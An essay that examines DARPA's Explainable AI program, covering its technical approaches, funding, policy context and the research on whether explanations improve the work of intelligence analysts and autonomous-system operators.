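The program was aimed at end users, who depend on a system's decisions, recommendations or actions. DARPA's examples were an intelligence analyst and a test operator for an autonomous system. A developer who wants to fix a model can look at its weights and training data and will accept technical output, but an analyst may know the subject under investigation well and know nothing about machine learning. DARPA therefore asked each team to build an explainable model and an explanation interface together. The interface might use pictures, text or examples, and it should let the user ask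 for more detail. Each team was to include both machine learning researchers and a group that studied how people use computers.

DARPA also wanted a separate team of psychologists to summarise what their field knew about explanation and turn it into a computational model that could predict how well an explanation would work. The team eventually produced descriptive models instead.

In slides from July 2016, Gunning described the aim as helping users to "understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. In the August call, the aim was for users to "appropriately trust" them. The added word matters because a program that set out to increase trust could succeed by making unreliable systems more persuasive. Gunning's August slides include "appropriate future use and trust" among the things to measure. But the change may have been less deliberate than it looks, because in late 2017 or later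 he still left out "appropriately" on one slide while including it on others.

### Three routes to an explanation

DARPA described three ways to produce explainable models and presented them as illustrations, so researchers could also propose something else.

Deep explanation keeps the deep network but changes its design or training so that people can interpret parts of it. In the small vehicle network, for example, the intermediate value h₁ had no intended meaning. A developer could collect examples that people had labelled as loitering and train the network so that h₁ was high for those and low for others. The system could then report that it had flagged a vehicle for loitering. DARPA cites early work in this direction, including a 2014 paper by Zeiler and Fergus that traced activity in the layers of an image classifier back to the picture to show what each layer responded to.

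DARPA also suggested training a second network to write the explanations. Its example was a 2016 paper by Hendricks and colleagues, whose system writes a sentence explaining why a photographed bird belongs to a particular species. The training rewards sentences that fit the picture and distinguish that species from others. Hendricks and colleagues called these sentences justifications, meaning that they describe how the picture is consistent with the label and may not reflect how the classifier reached it. The captions about fur and whiskers discussed earlier have the same weakness.

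Another route is to use interpretable models, which people can follow from the start. Bayesian Rule Lists, one of DARPA's examples, are ordered lists of if-then rules that a computer selects from data. A list for the vehicle problem might first assign a probability of 0.8 to any vehicle that has stood for more than 15 minutes over 2 km from a checkpoint, then 0.3 to any other vehicle at night. An analyst can dispute this list in the same way as the similar hand-written rule in the background section, but the computer found the thresholds. DARPA also included richer models, such as the program that learns handwriting from pen strokes, and methods for learning causes and effects. These explanatory models are the part of the call closest to what officials meant by a third wave.

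DARPA's third route, model induction, treats the existing model as a black box and experiments on it. DARPA cites LIME, a method by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin that makes many altered copies of one input, records the model's answers and fits a simple formula to them, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original.

A simplified version works on the vehicle network. The original vehicle had stood for 20 minutes, at night, 3 km from a checkpoint. Someone who cannot see the weights can still change one fact at a time and note the result:

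| Change | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| 10 minutes instead of 20 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Day instead of night | 1.31 | 0.79 |
| 2 km from the checkpoint instead of 3 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

For vehicles like this one, the network therefore behaves like the formula

s = 0.67x₁ + 0.08x₂ + 0.39x₃ − 1.2

where x₁ is the time in tens of minutes, x₂ is 1 at night and x₃ is the distance in kilometres. The long stop and the distance mostly account for the flag, and darkness made almost no difference. An analyst who had assumed that the system was reacting to the late hour would learn something useful.

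The formula can fail for a different vehicle. Suppose a second vehicle has stood for an hour in daylight, 1 km from a checkpoint. Its h₂ is zero, and the network gives it a score of 4.19. At night its score would be 3.64, so darkness lowers it by 0.55, whereas darkness raised the first vehicle's score by 0.08. The explanation of the first flag was accurate, but a user who took it to describe the whole system would be wrong about the second vehicle. This is a problem because DARPA wanted users to learn a system's strengths and weaknesses as well as the reasons for single decisions.

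DARPA thought researchers might extend this approach by using reasoning and story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations. Some of the planned tests could have caught explanations that were plausible but false. For example, the evaluator was to ask whether users could predict what a system would do next, and users who had believed a false explanation should do badly.

In July 2016 Gunning had offered recent research as evidence that the program could work, and two of the studies that DARPA cites in the call tested explanations on people. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students with training in machine learning, 10 trusted it before they saw explanations and 3 did afterwards. This is a good example of appropriate trust, because the students were right to become more suspicious.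 Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues gave people without training in machine learning a program that sorted messages by topic and explained its choices. These people understood the program 52% better than people who used an ordinary version, and they corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently.

Neither study shows that the full program was feasible. The students in the first understood machine learning, unlike DARPA's intended end users, and the second used a very simple model, as DARPA pointed out. Nobody had yet shown that explanations of a complicated model would help an ordinary user with a difficult job.

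DARPA wrote that there is "an inherent tension" between a model's accuracy and its explainability, but it cited no comparison to support this, and the chart in Gunning's slides labels its explainability scale "notional". Cynthia Rudin, a co-author of the Bayesian Rule Lists paper, later said it was a myth that the two must conflict. She argued that when the data consist of meaningful measurements, simple models often do about as well as complicated ones, which would leave images and video as the harder cases.

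### Teams, money and dates

Gunning told the researchers to expect about 8 to 12 development teams, each receiving $800,000 to $2 million a year, and one team to work on the psychology. The work was to start on 1 May 2017 and last four years. At those rates, the development teams alone would cost about $26 million to $96 million, although DARPA said in the call that it had not fixed the funding in advance.

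Researchers had about 12 weeks after the call, until 1 November 2016, to submit a full proposal. DARPA asked them to open with a summary that answered versions of Heilmeier's questions. It excluded research that would mainly lead to "evolutionary improvements" on existing practice.

In the first 18 months, each team would work on test problems it had proposed, in data analysis, autonomy or both. For the remaining 30 months, the evaluator would set common problems so that DARPA could compare the methods. At the end, the teams would deliver software that other developers could use. DARPA wanted this software to be open source as far as possible.

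DARPA funded 11 development teams, within the range that Gunning had given. His later slides list three teams working on both challenge problems, three on autonomy only and five on data analysis only. Universities led seven of the teams. The other four came from Charles River Analytics, PARC, SRI International and Raytheon BBN, all companies or research institutes with long experience of government contracts.

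### Whether the waves came first

DARPA formulated the XAI program in 2015 and spent about a year consulting researchers and working out its structure. Officials in the same office may already have been talking about waves of AI that year, but the 2016 documents contain little evidence that the idea shaped the call.

*Department of Defense Fiscal Year 2017 Science and Technology Programs* (Prabhakar, 2016), written testimony to a House subcommittee on 24 February 2016, described a single "new and powerful wave" of AI, based on recent advances in machine learning. Prabhakar said that people's interactions with machines were still quite limited compared with their interactions with one another. In response, she offered the Communicating with Computers program, which Gunning also managed and which aimed to have machines make better use of gestures, facial expressions and context. By 2 May, Prabhakar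 was describing a third wave whose machines would explain themselves. The XAI call was three months away, and the program was probably close to its final form.

Her talk and the call also have different starting points. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A New Wave of Artificial Intelligence* reports that Prabhakar thought films about humanoids, and the spread of products such as facial recognition, had given people a false impression that AI was exploding. The call begins by claiming that success in machine learning "has led to an explosion of new AI capabilities". For Prabhakar, the main problem with second-wave AI was its strange mistakes. In the call, DARPA treats the new models as effective but unable to explain themselves.

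The call divides the history of AI into two stages, symbolic reasoning and machine learning, which correspond to the first two waves. The third wave does not appear, and DARPA did not need it for its argument. A program that produced good explanations for deep networks would have met the call's aims without building any system that adapted to context or learned from a few examples.

DARPA connected the program to the third wave after the August 2016 call. The program page archived on 19 October 2016 describes the program's aims, two test areas and software toolkits, but doesn't mention waves. In December, Prabhakar put explainable AI at the top of her list of third-wave technologies. Gunning's August 2016 slides begin with the need for explanations, while his later slides present the three waves first. A 2018 version of the program page, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, repeats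 most of the 2016 text but adds that XAI is one of a handful of programs expected to enable "third-wave AI systems". According to the new sentence, such systems will build explanatory models of the world, which few of the program's methods were designed to do.

The waves could still have mattered inside the agency. Launchbury and Prabhakar, the two directors who had to approve the program, also presented the waves in public, and they may have liked the proposal because it fitted their view of where AI should go. But DARPA had wanted machines that explain themselves well before then. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) describes a 2010 DARPA call for a "smart camera" that would recognise activities and explain its reasoning by displaying the relevant pieces of video. Most likely, the problem of opaque models led to the program, and the wave story gave DARPA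 a way to present it alongside its other AI research.

### Enlistment and the general problem

Widder and colleagues also criticize how the military funds AI research. They collected 7,187 documents from Defense Department funding calls issued between 2007 and 2023, used software to search and group them, and read a selection closely. They argue that such calls enlist academic researchers in military aims. Applicants must learn to describe problems as the department does, and the label "basic research" makes it easier for them to avoid thinking about weapons. Researchers also influence the department, because officials adopt the methods that are fashionable among researchers.

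One pattern they found is the "one small problem", in which the writers of a call praise a technology, name a limitation that keeps it from military use, and offer money to remove the limitation. The writers of a 2021 call, for example, credit reinforcement learning with "dramatic success" at games such as chess and Go, then question whether it applies to "problems of practical interest".

Widder and colleagues do not discuss the XAI program, but its call closely fits the pattern they describe. It opens with the words "Dramatic success", and the small problem is that the machines cannot explain themselves. The call fits their timeline less well. They write that until about 2020 the department considered deep learning wholly unsuitable for military problems, and they quote a 2018 call that refers to its "crippling fragility". But in 2016 DARPA already considered deep learning so prominent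 that the XAI program should try several ways of explaining it. Their timeline draws mainly on three long-running grant series, so DARPA may have moved earlier than the rest of the department.

The influence was mutual in the XAI program too. The call cites papers by researchers at Berkeley, UCLA, Oregon State University and SRI International, and all four institutions then led funded teams. The terms were generous by military standards. DARPA did not expect to restrict the publication of fundamental research, and teams could take their first test problems from public sources such as Kaggle, a website for data competitions. Widder and colleagues would probably see those terms as part of how the military enlists researchers, since a researcher explaining pictures of birds need not think about surveillance.

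DARPA's choices affected which version of the problem the teams worked on. Gunning's diagram shows the explanation going to a user with a task, and leaves out the people the system judges. The driver of the flagged vehicle might have the strongest interest in knowing why it was flagged, and could also point out an error the analyst would miss, such as not realizing that the vehicle had broken down. In lending or medicine, the customer or patient would often be the first to ask for reasons.

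The critics also quote a 2022 DARPA call in which officials describe trust as key to the department's "success in adoption of autonomy". On that view, explanations are a way to get people to accept more automation. The XAI call's phrase "appropriately trust" partly answers this worry, because an explanation can count as a success if it persuades an operator not to use a system.

Opaque models were arguably a problem for civilian fields as well as the military. DARPA's program update of November 2017 lists transportation, security, medicine, finance and law alongside the military as fields that need explainable AI. The October 2016 program page says that others could develop the finished toolkits for "defense or commercial applications". The National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), which covers both civilian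 and military research, calls for assurance that AI systems will operate in a "well-understood manner" before they are widely used. Launchbury sat on the task force that drafted the plan, with officials from health, energy and space agencies.

This reply shows that the need was real and that the military did not invent it, but DARPA's version of the need may still have differed from everyone else's. A bank could use the program's software to explain a credit model to its own staff, but it would have to find out for itself what a customer refused a loan could understand, because neither of the program's two test areas included such a person.

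## The intelligence analyst who receives recommendations

DARPA based its case for explainable AI on two imagined users, one of them an intelligence analyst. Software searches large amounts of video, pictures and text and recommends items that may deserve attention. The analyst decides which to investigate further and which to report as evidence. In AFCEA's *AI, Please Explain Yourself*, Gunning says analysts already use some automated tools to search vast amounts of data, and that an application that could also explain why an item is relevant would be very useful.

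DARPA's 2016 call described three difficulties for the analyst. The algorithms often produce false alarms, which the analyst has to weed out. They are also subject to model drift, becoming less accurate as the world changes from what it was in their training data. Even when a recommendation is correct, the analyst has to spend time working out whether the item supports or contradicts a hypothesis. DARPA wrote that "effective explanations would greatly help with all of these tasks". The word "effective" makes this almost true by definition, and it left open whether researchers could build such explanations.

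### A queue of false alarms

Suppose an analyst has 10,000 video clips, of which 20 show something important, such as trucks loading at a site under watch. (These numbers are invented.) A detector catches 90% of the 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,980. The analyst therefore receives 18 relevant clips and 499 false alarms, so only 3.5% of the 517 flagged clips are relevant. The detector is fairly accurate, but irrelevant clips outnumber relevant ones by 499 to 1, so even a 5% false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct flags.

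Now suppose each flag comes with an explanation, such as the caption "Two trucks performing a loading activity" from one of Gunning's slides. A good system might also mark the frames it relied on, and the analyst could see at once from those frames that the "trucks" are parked buses. If explanations let her discard 80% of the false alarms but also led her to discard one real clip, 17 of the remaining 117 or so clips would be real, or 14.5%. That is a big improvement, but she would have to discard about 97% of the false alarms before half of the remaining clips were real.

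This comparison overstates the benefit of the explanations, because an analyst without them would not accept every flag. Suppose she can discard half of the false alarms by watching the clips, again losing one real clip. She then has 17 real clips among about 267. If the software adds fluent descriptions of loading operations that never took place, she may trust them despite her doubts and discard only 20% of the false alarms.

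| Case | Real clips kept | False alarms kept | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst accepts every flag | 18 | 499 | 3.5% |
| Explanations expose most false alarms | 17 | about 100 | 14.5% |
| Analyst judges the clips without explanations | 17 | about 250 | 6.4% |
| Persuasive explanations | 18 | about 399 | 4.3% |

With the persuasive explanations, the analyst accepted one more real clip than she did on her own judgement alone, but also about 150 more false alarms. A researcher who looked only at how she handled the correct flags would record an improvement. Reading 517 explanations at one minute each would also take her more than a working day.

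Explanations accompany only flagged clips, so they cannot help with the two important clips that the detector missed. This limitation matters when the data drift. Suppose people at the site switch to a different type of truck and the detector catches only 60% of the important clips instead of 90%. The queue would shrink from 517 flags to 511, which nobody would notice. Explanations might hint at the problem if they kept mentioning features of the old trucks, just as explanations that pointed to snow exposed the faulty wolf classifier. But the analyst would have to compare explanations across many flags, and testing the detector on recent clips with known contents would reveal the drop more directly.

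### What the program tested

The Naval Research Laboratory was the XAI program's evaluator, and Gunning and Aha describe the experiments it prepared for the teams. Users would do a task under four conditions: with an explanation for every recommendation, with partial explanations, with the same system but no explanations, and with a standard system that could not explain itself. The comparison with the standard system matters because a team might have made its model less accurate to make it explainable. Its users could then do better with the explanations than without them and still do worse than people using the standard system.

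The teams were also to measure whether users liked the explanations, whether they understood the system well enough to predict its behaviour, how well they did the task, and whether they knew when to trust the system. An explanation can improve some of these without improving the others. For example, an analyst may like an explanation and understand the detector better because of it, but still report the same false alarms.

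The test material did not closely resemble an analyst's work. DARPA had asked for problems that combined video with other kinds of data and needed explanations "not obvious in the video alone". Teams working on data analysis chose tasks such as answering questions about everyday pictures, detecting pedestrians and recognising activities in cooking videos. Berkeley's list was broader and included xView, a collection of satellite images. In notes to his August 2016 slides, Gunning wrote that "surrogate users" would stand in for analysts and decide which recommendations were false alarms. An explanation adds little if these users can answer a question by glancing at the picture.

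*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Matt Turek, who managed the program after Gunning, presents the program's results. The user studies had about 12,700 participants. Some 10,800 of them worked through the experiments unsupervised, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and researchers guided the other 1,900. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was difficult enough, and the mental effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Turek also reports that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong and were particularly valuable in unusual cases.

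That last finding would be very good news for the analyst, since more than 96% of the flags in her queue are wrong. But Turek's summary gives no effect sizes and pools studies of very different systems, so it is hard to know how much to rely on it.

The slides do give figures for a use of explanation methods that needs no user. Berkeley's "guided zoom" technique checks whether the evidence behind a classifier's decision resembles the evidence it used in training, and corrects some of its mistakes. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. The analyst might benefit more from this than from any explanation on her screen. In the example, a detector that wrongly flagged 4% of irrelevant clips instead of 5% would spare her about 100 false alarms without giving her any explanations to read.

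### Understanding, trust and accuracy

Another study in the XAI program, by Rutgers University and GE Healthcare, shows how understanding can improve separately from accuracy. The system looked for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in medical images. It explained each decision with examples from its training data, which an algorithm chose as most likely to teach a person why the system decided as it did. According to Turek, radiologists could predict the system's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition.

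So the radiologists did learn about the algorithm, but it is not obvious that this would help the analyst. She already has the detector's answer and needs to know whether it is right. Being able to predict a system's answers is more useful to someone who has to decide in advance where to use it.

In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system was and how much its users trusted it. The correlation concerns users' attitudes and doesn't show whether they relied on the systems at the right times.

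The evidence on accuracy is much less encouraging. The broadest review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects in standard deviations, which allow comparison across different tasks and in which 0.2 counts as small. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23. Whether the AI's output came with an explanation made no significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers give the question less attention.

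It did matter whether people or the AI were better at the task alone. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a set of experiments in which people and AI worked on different problems with the same interface. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%, so people would have done better to accept all of the AI's answers. In identifying birds, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to overrule the AI.

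The analyst is probably more like the bird-watchers, because a trained person who watches a flagged clip should usually be able to tell what is in it. She needs the detector because she cannot watch all 10,000 clips. Vaccaro and colleagues excluded tasks that a person or an AI could not do alone, so their average is little evidence of the detector's value. Their result on explanations is more relevant, since it concerns what a person does with a recommendation.

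*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a later experiment in which people followed correct advice 69.9% of the time without explanations and 74.6% with them. They overruled wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be chance. Explanations improved the overall result, but there was no sign that they helped people tell good advice from bad.

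Such a gain depends on the advice being right reasonably often. If the analyst followed correct and incorrect flags at those rates, explanations would lead her to accept less than one extra real clip and about 12 extra false alarms. This is only an illustration, since a real analyst would soon become more sceptical than the people in the experiment. Still, a general increase in agreement helps much less when nearly all the recommendations are wrong.

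Some experiments have found that explanations make people agree with an AI more often without making them more accurate. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reported this result in a study of about 6,400 decisions, when a language model added neutral or mildly persuasive explanations to an AI's predictions. Extremely persuasive explanations had less effect on agreement, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

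Turek's finding that explanations help most when the AI is wrong has not held up well either. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people saw the AI's prediction first and the explanation afterwards. After the explanation, their accuracy was unchanged at 33.67% when the prediction was wrong and fell from 64.81% to 62.04% when it was correct. People who judged factual claims in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reported using the explanations more often when the AI was correct (55.5%) than when it was wrong (48.1%). The researchers had expected explanations of the AI's uncertainty to help people decide when to disagree, but the type of explanation made no difference to how often they accepted wrong answers.

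Averages can also hide large differences between users. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports how often people switched to an AI's answer when it disagreed with their first choice and was wrong. Among those who read a text explanation, people with no experience of AI switched 73.3% of the time, while people with experience switched 36.9% of the time. When the explanation was a bar chart, the experienced users switched 59.0% of the time. An interface that protects one analyst might therefore mislead another.

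### Explanations that the analyst can check

Explanations have also had clear successes. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), people did tasks from their own professions with an AI that gave only a prediction, or with one that also highlighted the parts of the image behind it. In a manufacturing task, the highlights reduced the median error rate to a fifth of the rate without them.

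Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of participant type, so expertise does not seem to account for this. A better explanation comes from *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a review of earlier experiments, which argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. A highlight on an image shows an expert where to look, and she can then judge that spot herself. A marked frame and time stamp would let the analyst do the same, as would a link to the shipping record that the system had matched to the truck. A statement that a clip resembles earlier loading operations would not, because she cannot check the resemblance without seeing the other clips.

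*The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023) is the study closest to DARPA's scenario. Hood is a researcher at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government. He recruited 75 imagery analysts, of whom 47 finished, and asked them to count four-door sedans in blurry satellite images. An AI suggested a number for each image. Some analysts saw only the number, while others saw the results of six algorithms, with statistics on how well each one fitted the data and a short lesson on choosing between them. The analysts who got more detail were off by 3.94 cars on average, and the others by 6.06.

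This is weaker support for DARPA than it looks, because the AI was fake. Hood drew its suggestions at random around the correct number, so the statistics contained no clue about whether a particular suggestion was right. The analysts with more detail cannot have done better by using it to catch the AI's errors. They also relied on the suggestions about as much as the others did. Perhaps the table of figures made them look at the images more carefully, which would be a benefit but not the one DARPA intended.

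In a second experiment, Hood asked 124 business analysts and editors to count errors in a text, and let half of them choose how much detail they received. Of those with a choice, 68% preferred the version with less explanation. They also finished the task more often, at 89% against 45% of those without a choice. Users in the XAI program said they preferred systems that explained themselves, but professionals with work to finish may not want this kind of explanation every time.

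Feedback may matter as much as explanation. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' review. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 decisions with no practice, and participants never learned which of their answers were right. When people working with an AI had explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both, they did better by 0.30, though the uncertainty range included zero.

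None of the experiments varied the feedback, so something else about those studies could account for the difference. But the result makes sense, because a person who sees a reason and then learns the outcome can work out which kinds of reasons tend to come with mistakes. This is difficult in intelligence work, where an analyst who dismisses a flag may never find out whether the clip mattered, and one who reports it may wait months for an answer. An agency could make up for this by mixing clips with known contents into the queue and telling analysts afterwards how they did.

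### DARPA's defence

DARPA treated the benefit of explanations as an open question. In the call, it described measuring their effectiveness as "a research challenge in its own right" and asked each team to propose its own measures. DARPA's list of measures included task performance, meaning whether the explanation improves the user's decision, and artificial tasks meant to reveal what the user had understood. Turek's remarks on easy tasks and mental effort suggest that the tests found some explanations that did not help.

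DARPA's call ranked explaining a single decision as the most basic ability of an explainable system, and conveying the system's overall strengths and weaknesses as a more advanced one. Nearly all of the experiments above tested only the more basic ability, attaching one explanation to one recommendation. The analyst might find it far more useful to learn that the detector mistakes buses for trucks after dark. If 300 of the 499 false alarms were night footage of a bus depot, knowing this could let the analyst clear more than half of the queue, at the risk of losing any real clip filmed there. Berger and colleagues cite some evidence for this approach, a 2025 experiment by Tobias Rieger and colleagues in which explaining an AI's weaknesses improved people's performance on a control task.

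This defence supports the research plan better than it supports the claim that explanations would greatly help analysts. Turek's summary of the program does not separate professional analysts from online volunteers, so it cannot show whether that claim is true. The later experiments support the narrower claim that explanations help when the user can check them against the evidence, and perhaps when she also learns how her decisions turned out.

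## The operator who must decide when to use an autonomous system

DARPA's other imagined user was a test pilot or operator who sends out an unmanned vehicle and then has to decide when to use it again. An analyst judges one recommendation at a time and can often check it by watching the clip, but an operator has to judge the vehicle as a whole, mostly from past missions, and the next mission may depend on that judgment.

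### A debrief for a machine

In its 2016 call, DARPA predicted that the military would develop a variety of autonomous systems and that test operators would have to determine "how and when to use these systems in future missions". Gunning told AFCEA that unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and ships would probably go on long missions under machine-learned decision-making policies. When a vehicle came back, its operator would want to "do a debrief" and find out why it had succeeded, failed or turned around.

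A policy in this sense is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. DARPA wanted teams to work on reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions, often in a simulator, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. The reward may come many steps after the action that earned it, so a sensible action can be puzzling at the time. A drone that flies away from its target might be setting up a better approach, or it might have lost the target.

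In its slides for applicants, DARPA put the explanation in an after-action review, after which the operator "decides which future tasks to delegate". DARPA did not argue for this timing, but it fits the operator's decision, which comes between missions. It is also practical, since a vehicle on a long mission may be out of contact for much of the time. And the Defense Science Board (2016), a committee of advisers to the Secretary of Defense, found in a study of autonomy that people are bad at suddenly taking over an automated task and working out what has gone wrong. An operator who reads the explanation the next morning does not have to do this under pressure, but by then it is too late to save the mission.

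DARPA was most interested in explanations of high-level decisions, and much less in explanations of motor control. A drone that adjusts its motors 50 times a second would make 360,000 adjustments on a two-hour flight, and explaining them would not help the operator. The operator may need to hear about only three or four choices, such as the route, a detour and the decision to turn back. These are also the choices the operator can influence by giving the drone different tasks.

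The two levels are not always separate, though. Perhaps the drone turned back because its battery was low, and the battery was low because the motor control had wasted power fighting the wind. "It turned back to save its battery" would be true, but an operator who heard only that might limit the drone to short trips when it needed only calmer weather. DARPA partly allowed for such cases by letting explanations cover planning and control software as well as the learned policy.

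DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) gave applicants more detail about this user. Users would be experts in the missions but not in machine learning, and the system should show them how uncertain it was. An explanation had to give an understandable rationale for the decision, but it did not have to persuade anyone that it was correct. Teams could choose test problems with no connection to defence, such as driverless cars.

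Six teams worked on autonomy. Charles River Analytics, for example, planned to add and remove concepts that a user would recognise, record how the system's behaviour changed, and turn the results into a narrative. According to Gunning and Aha, Berkeley chose a driving simulator and the strategy game StarCraft II as its test settings. Both are good for testing whether people can predict what a learned policy will do, but a wrong prediction there has no real consequences, such as the loss of an aircraft.

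### What a test score leaves out

Operators already have the results of earlier tests. DARPA also wanted to give them explanations, because conditions in the field often differ from those a system was designed for, and because people would want to use the systems for unplanned missions.

Suppose testers fly a supply drone on 200 missions. (The numbers are invented.)

| Destination | Flights | Successes | Success rate |
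|---|---|---|---|
| Open country | 160 | 152 | 95% |
| Towns | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| All | 200 | 180 | 90% |

The drone has an overall success rate of 90%, with 70% on flights to towns and 95% on other flights. If four-fifths of next month's flights will go to towns, an operator should expect a success rate of 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 95% = 75%. The drop comes entirely from the change in the mix of missions.

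To work this out, the operator needed only a breakdown of the results by terrain, not an explanation. But testers can break down results only by the conditions they recorded. Suppose they tested the drone in towns at night, and it found its landing sites by the pattern of the street lamps. The lamps were always on, so nobody recorded their state. The 70% would then be worthless as a forecast for a town in a blackout, and the operator could not tell this from the table. A debrief that showed the drone relying on the lamps would warn the operator before the first blackout flight.

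### Trust in defence policy, 2012 to 2017

The Defense Department had been working on the same problem for several years. In November 2012 it issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. As the Defense Science Board summarised it, the directive separates weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, weapons that a person supervises and can stop, and weapons that select and attack targets on their own once activated. The department did not ban any of these, but it required appropriate human judgment over the use of force and a much more rigorous review for autonomous weapons. Developers also had to put them through extensive verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it does the job its users need.

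So the department first tried to settle the question of trust with reviews and tests. The directive covered only weapons, not supply drones or most other uses of autonomy, but the Board worried that public suspicion of lethal machines could spread to those uses too.

Trust became more urgent with the "third offset", a mid-2010s strategy for regaining a military advantage over rivals such as Russia and China. Earlier offsets relied on nuclear weapons and then precision weapons. C4ISRNET's *DARPA works to ensure man can trust machine* describes the third, at a basic level, as a plan for people and machines to work in teams. Such a plan fails if people don't trust the machines enough to use them.

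The strategy also made testing harder. In *Strategy and Implementation of the Department of Defense's Technology Offsets Initiative*, Prabhakar (2016) told a Senate subcommittee that the United States was unlikely to enjoy another decades-long lead because advanced technology now spreads quickly. She concluded that the military needed systems "designed to evolve, grow and adapt". A system that keeps changing after testing will differ somewhat from the version that passed.

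The Defense Science Board's study, which the department cleared for publication in June 2016, made trust the central problem and called it "core to DoD's success in broader adoption of autonomy". The Board predicted that without trust, the military would use autonomous systems only in extreme cases, such as missions that could not be done any other way. It also warned that both too much and too little trust would lead to misuse, which is close to DARPA's idea of appropriate trust.

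The Board listed reasons people found it hard to judge these machines. A machine may have different sensors from its human teammates and may reach its conclusions in a very different way. It may not detect that it has left the conditions its designers planned for. People may be unable to see what it is doing, predict its next move, redirect it or find out afterwards why it acted. The Board also recalled airline accidents of the 1990s in which the crew was trying to stay on the approach path to the runway while the flight computer was aborting the landing, and nobody noticed the conflict in time.

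The Board recommended that machines be able to tell people what they are doing and why, and that people be able to clarify a vague command. The XAI program took up only the first recommendation. DARPA also told applicants that the program covered research on how explanations create trust, but not the general problem of trust between people and machines.

DARPA's leaders were less careful about these limits when they spoke in public. In June 2017 Steven Walker, the acting director, told a cyber defence conference in Baltimore that a neural network takes in data, "spits out an answer and 90 percent of the time it's right". He continued, "But that last 10 percent, sometimes it really screws up". C4ISRNET cited his remarks alongside Prabhakar's toothbrush picture and described a hypothetical drone whose software mistakes a rake for an AK-47.

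Walker's 90% was probably a round number, but it shows why such a system is riskier for an operator than for an analyst. If a mission depends on five decisions in a row, each is right 90% of the time, and the errors are unrelated, all five will be right on only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of missions. According to C4ISRNET, Walker said the XAI program would find out what makes a person comfortable working with a machine. That is a worse goal than the one in DARPA's call, since a person can be comfortable with a machine that is about to fail.

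Frank Kelley, the Navy's senior official for unmanned systems, described operators throwing a master switch and praying that the laboratories knew what they were doing. Answering him at a Navy League conference, Fred Kennedy, who directed DARPA's Tactical Technology Office, said that "the system has to tell us what it's thinking" and that this is "where the trust gets built," according to Knapp in *DARPA official*.

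### The case for testing

Another possible answer to Kelley's complaint is to make sure that the laboratories do know what they are doing. Passengers board an airliner without an explanation of the autopilot's decisions. They rely on the engineers who specified how it should behave, the tests it passed and the known limits within which pilots use it.

JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, came close to this position in January 2017. Like DARPA, it found deep neural networks opaque. A summary by the Federation of American Scientists (2017) quotes its view that their workings are "almost unknowably intricate", and that people have very little intuition for how they fail. But JASON was most concerned that AI researchers had not systematically addressed the "ilities", among them reliability, maintainability, "debug-ability" and "attackability". JASON was not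 sure that anyone could apply the usual methods of verification and validation to these systems. It called this "a potential roadblock" to military use, especially for lethal systems, where someone has to be accountable for the result.

On this point, JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* mainly recommends that the department support a discipline of AI engineering, with particular attention to the "ilities". Its other recommendations concern matters such as data, computing power and AI that augments human abilities. It does not recommend that systems explain themselves.

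Unlike an explanation, testing gives the operator an estimate of the failure rate with a known margin of error. If a drone's true failure rate is p, the chance that it flies n missions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, this chance drops below 5% at 299 flights, so after 299 clean flights an operator can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean flights. The operator also does not have to trust anything the drone reports about itself, since an explanation can be plausible and false.

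Mathematical proof can go further than tests, and it doesn't require the system to explain its decisions. Prabhakar told the senators about a DARPA program, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems, that used formal methods, meaning proofs that software has certain properties. Its researchers rebuilt the mission computer software of a Little Bird helicopter. DARPA then gave a team of attackers access to the helicopter and its source code, and they could not reach the flight controls.

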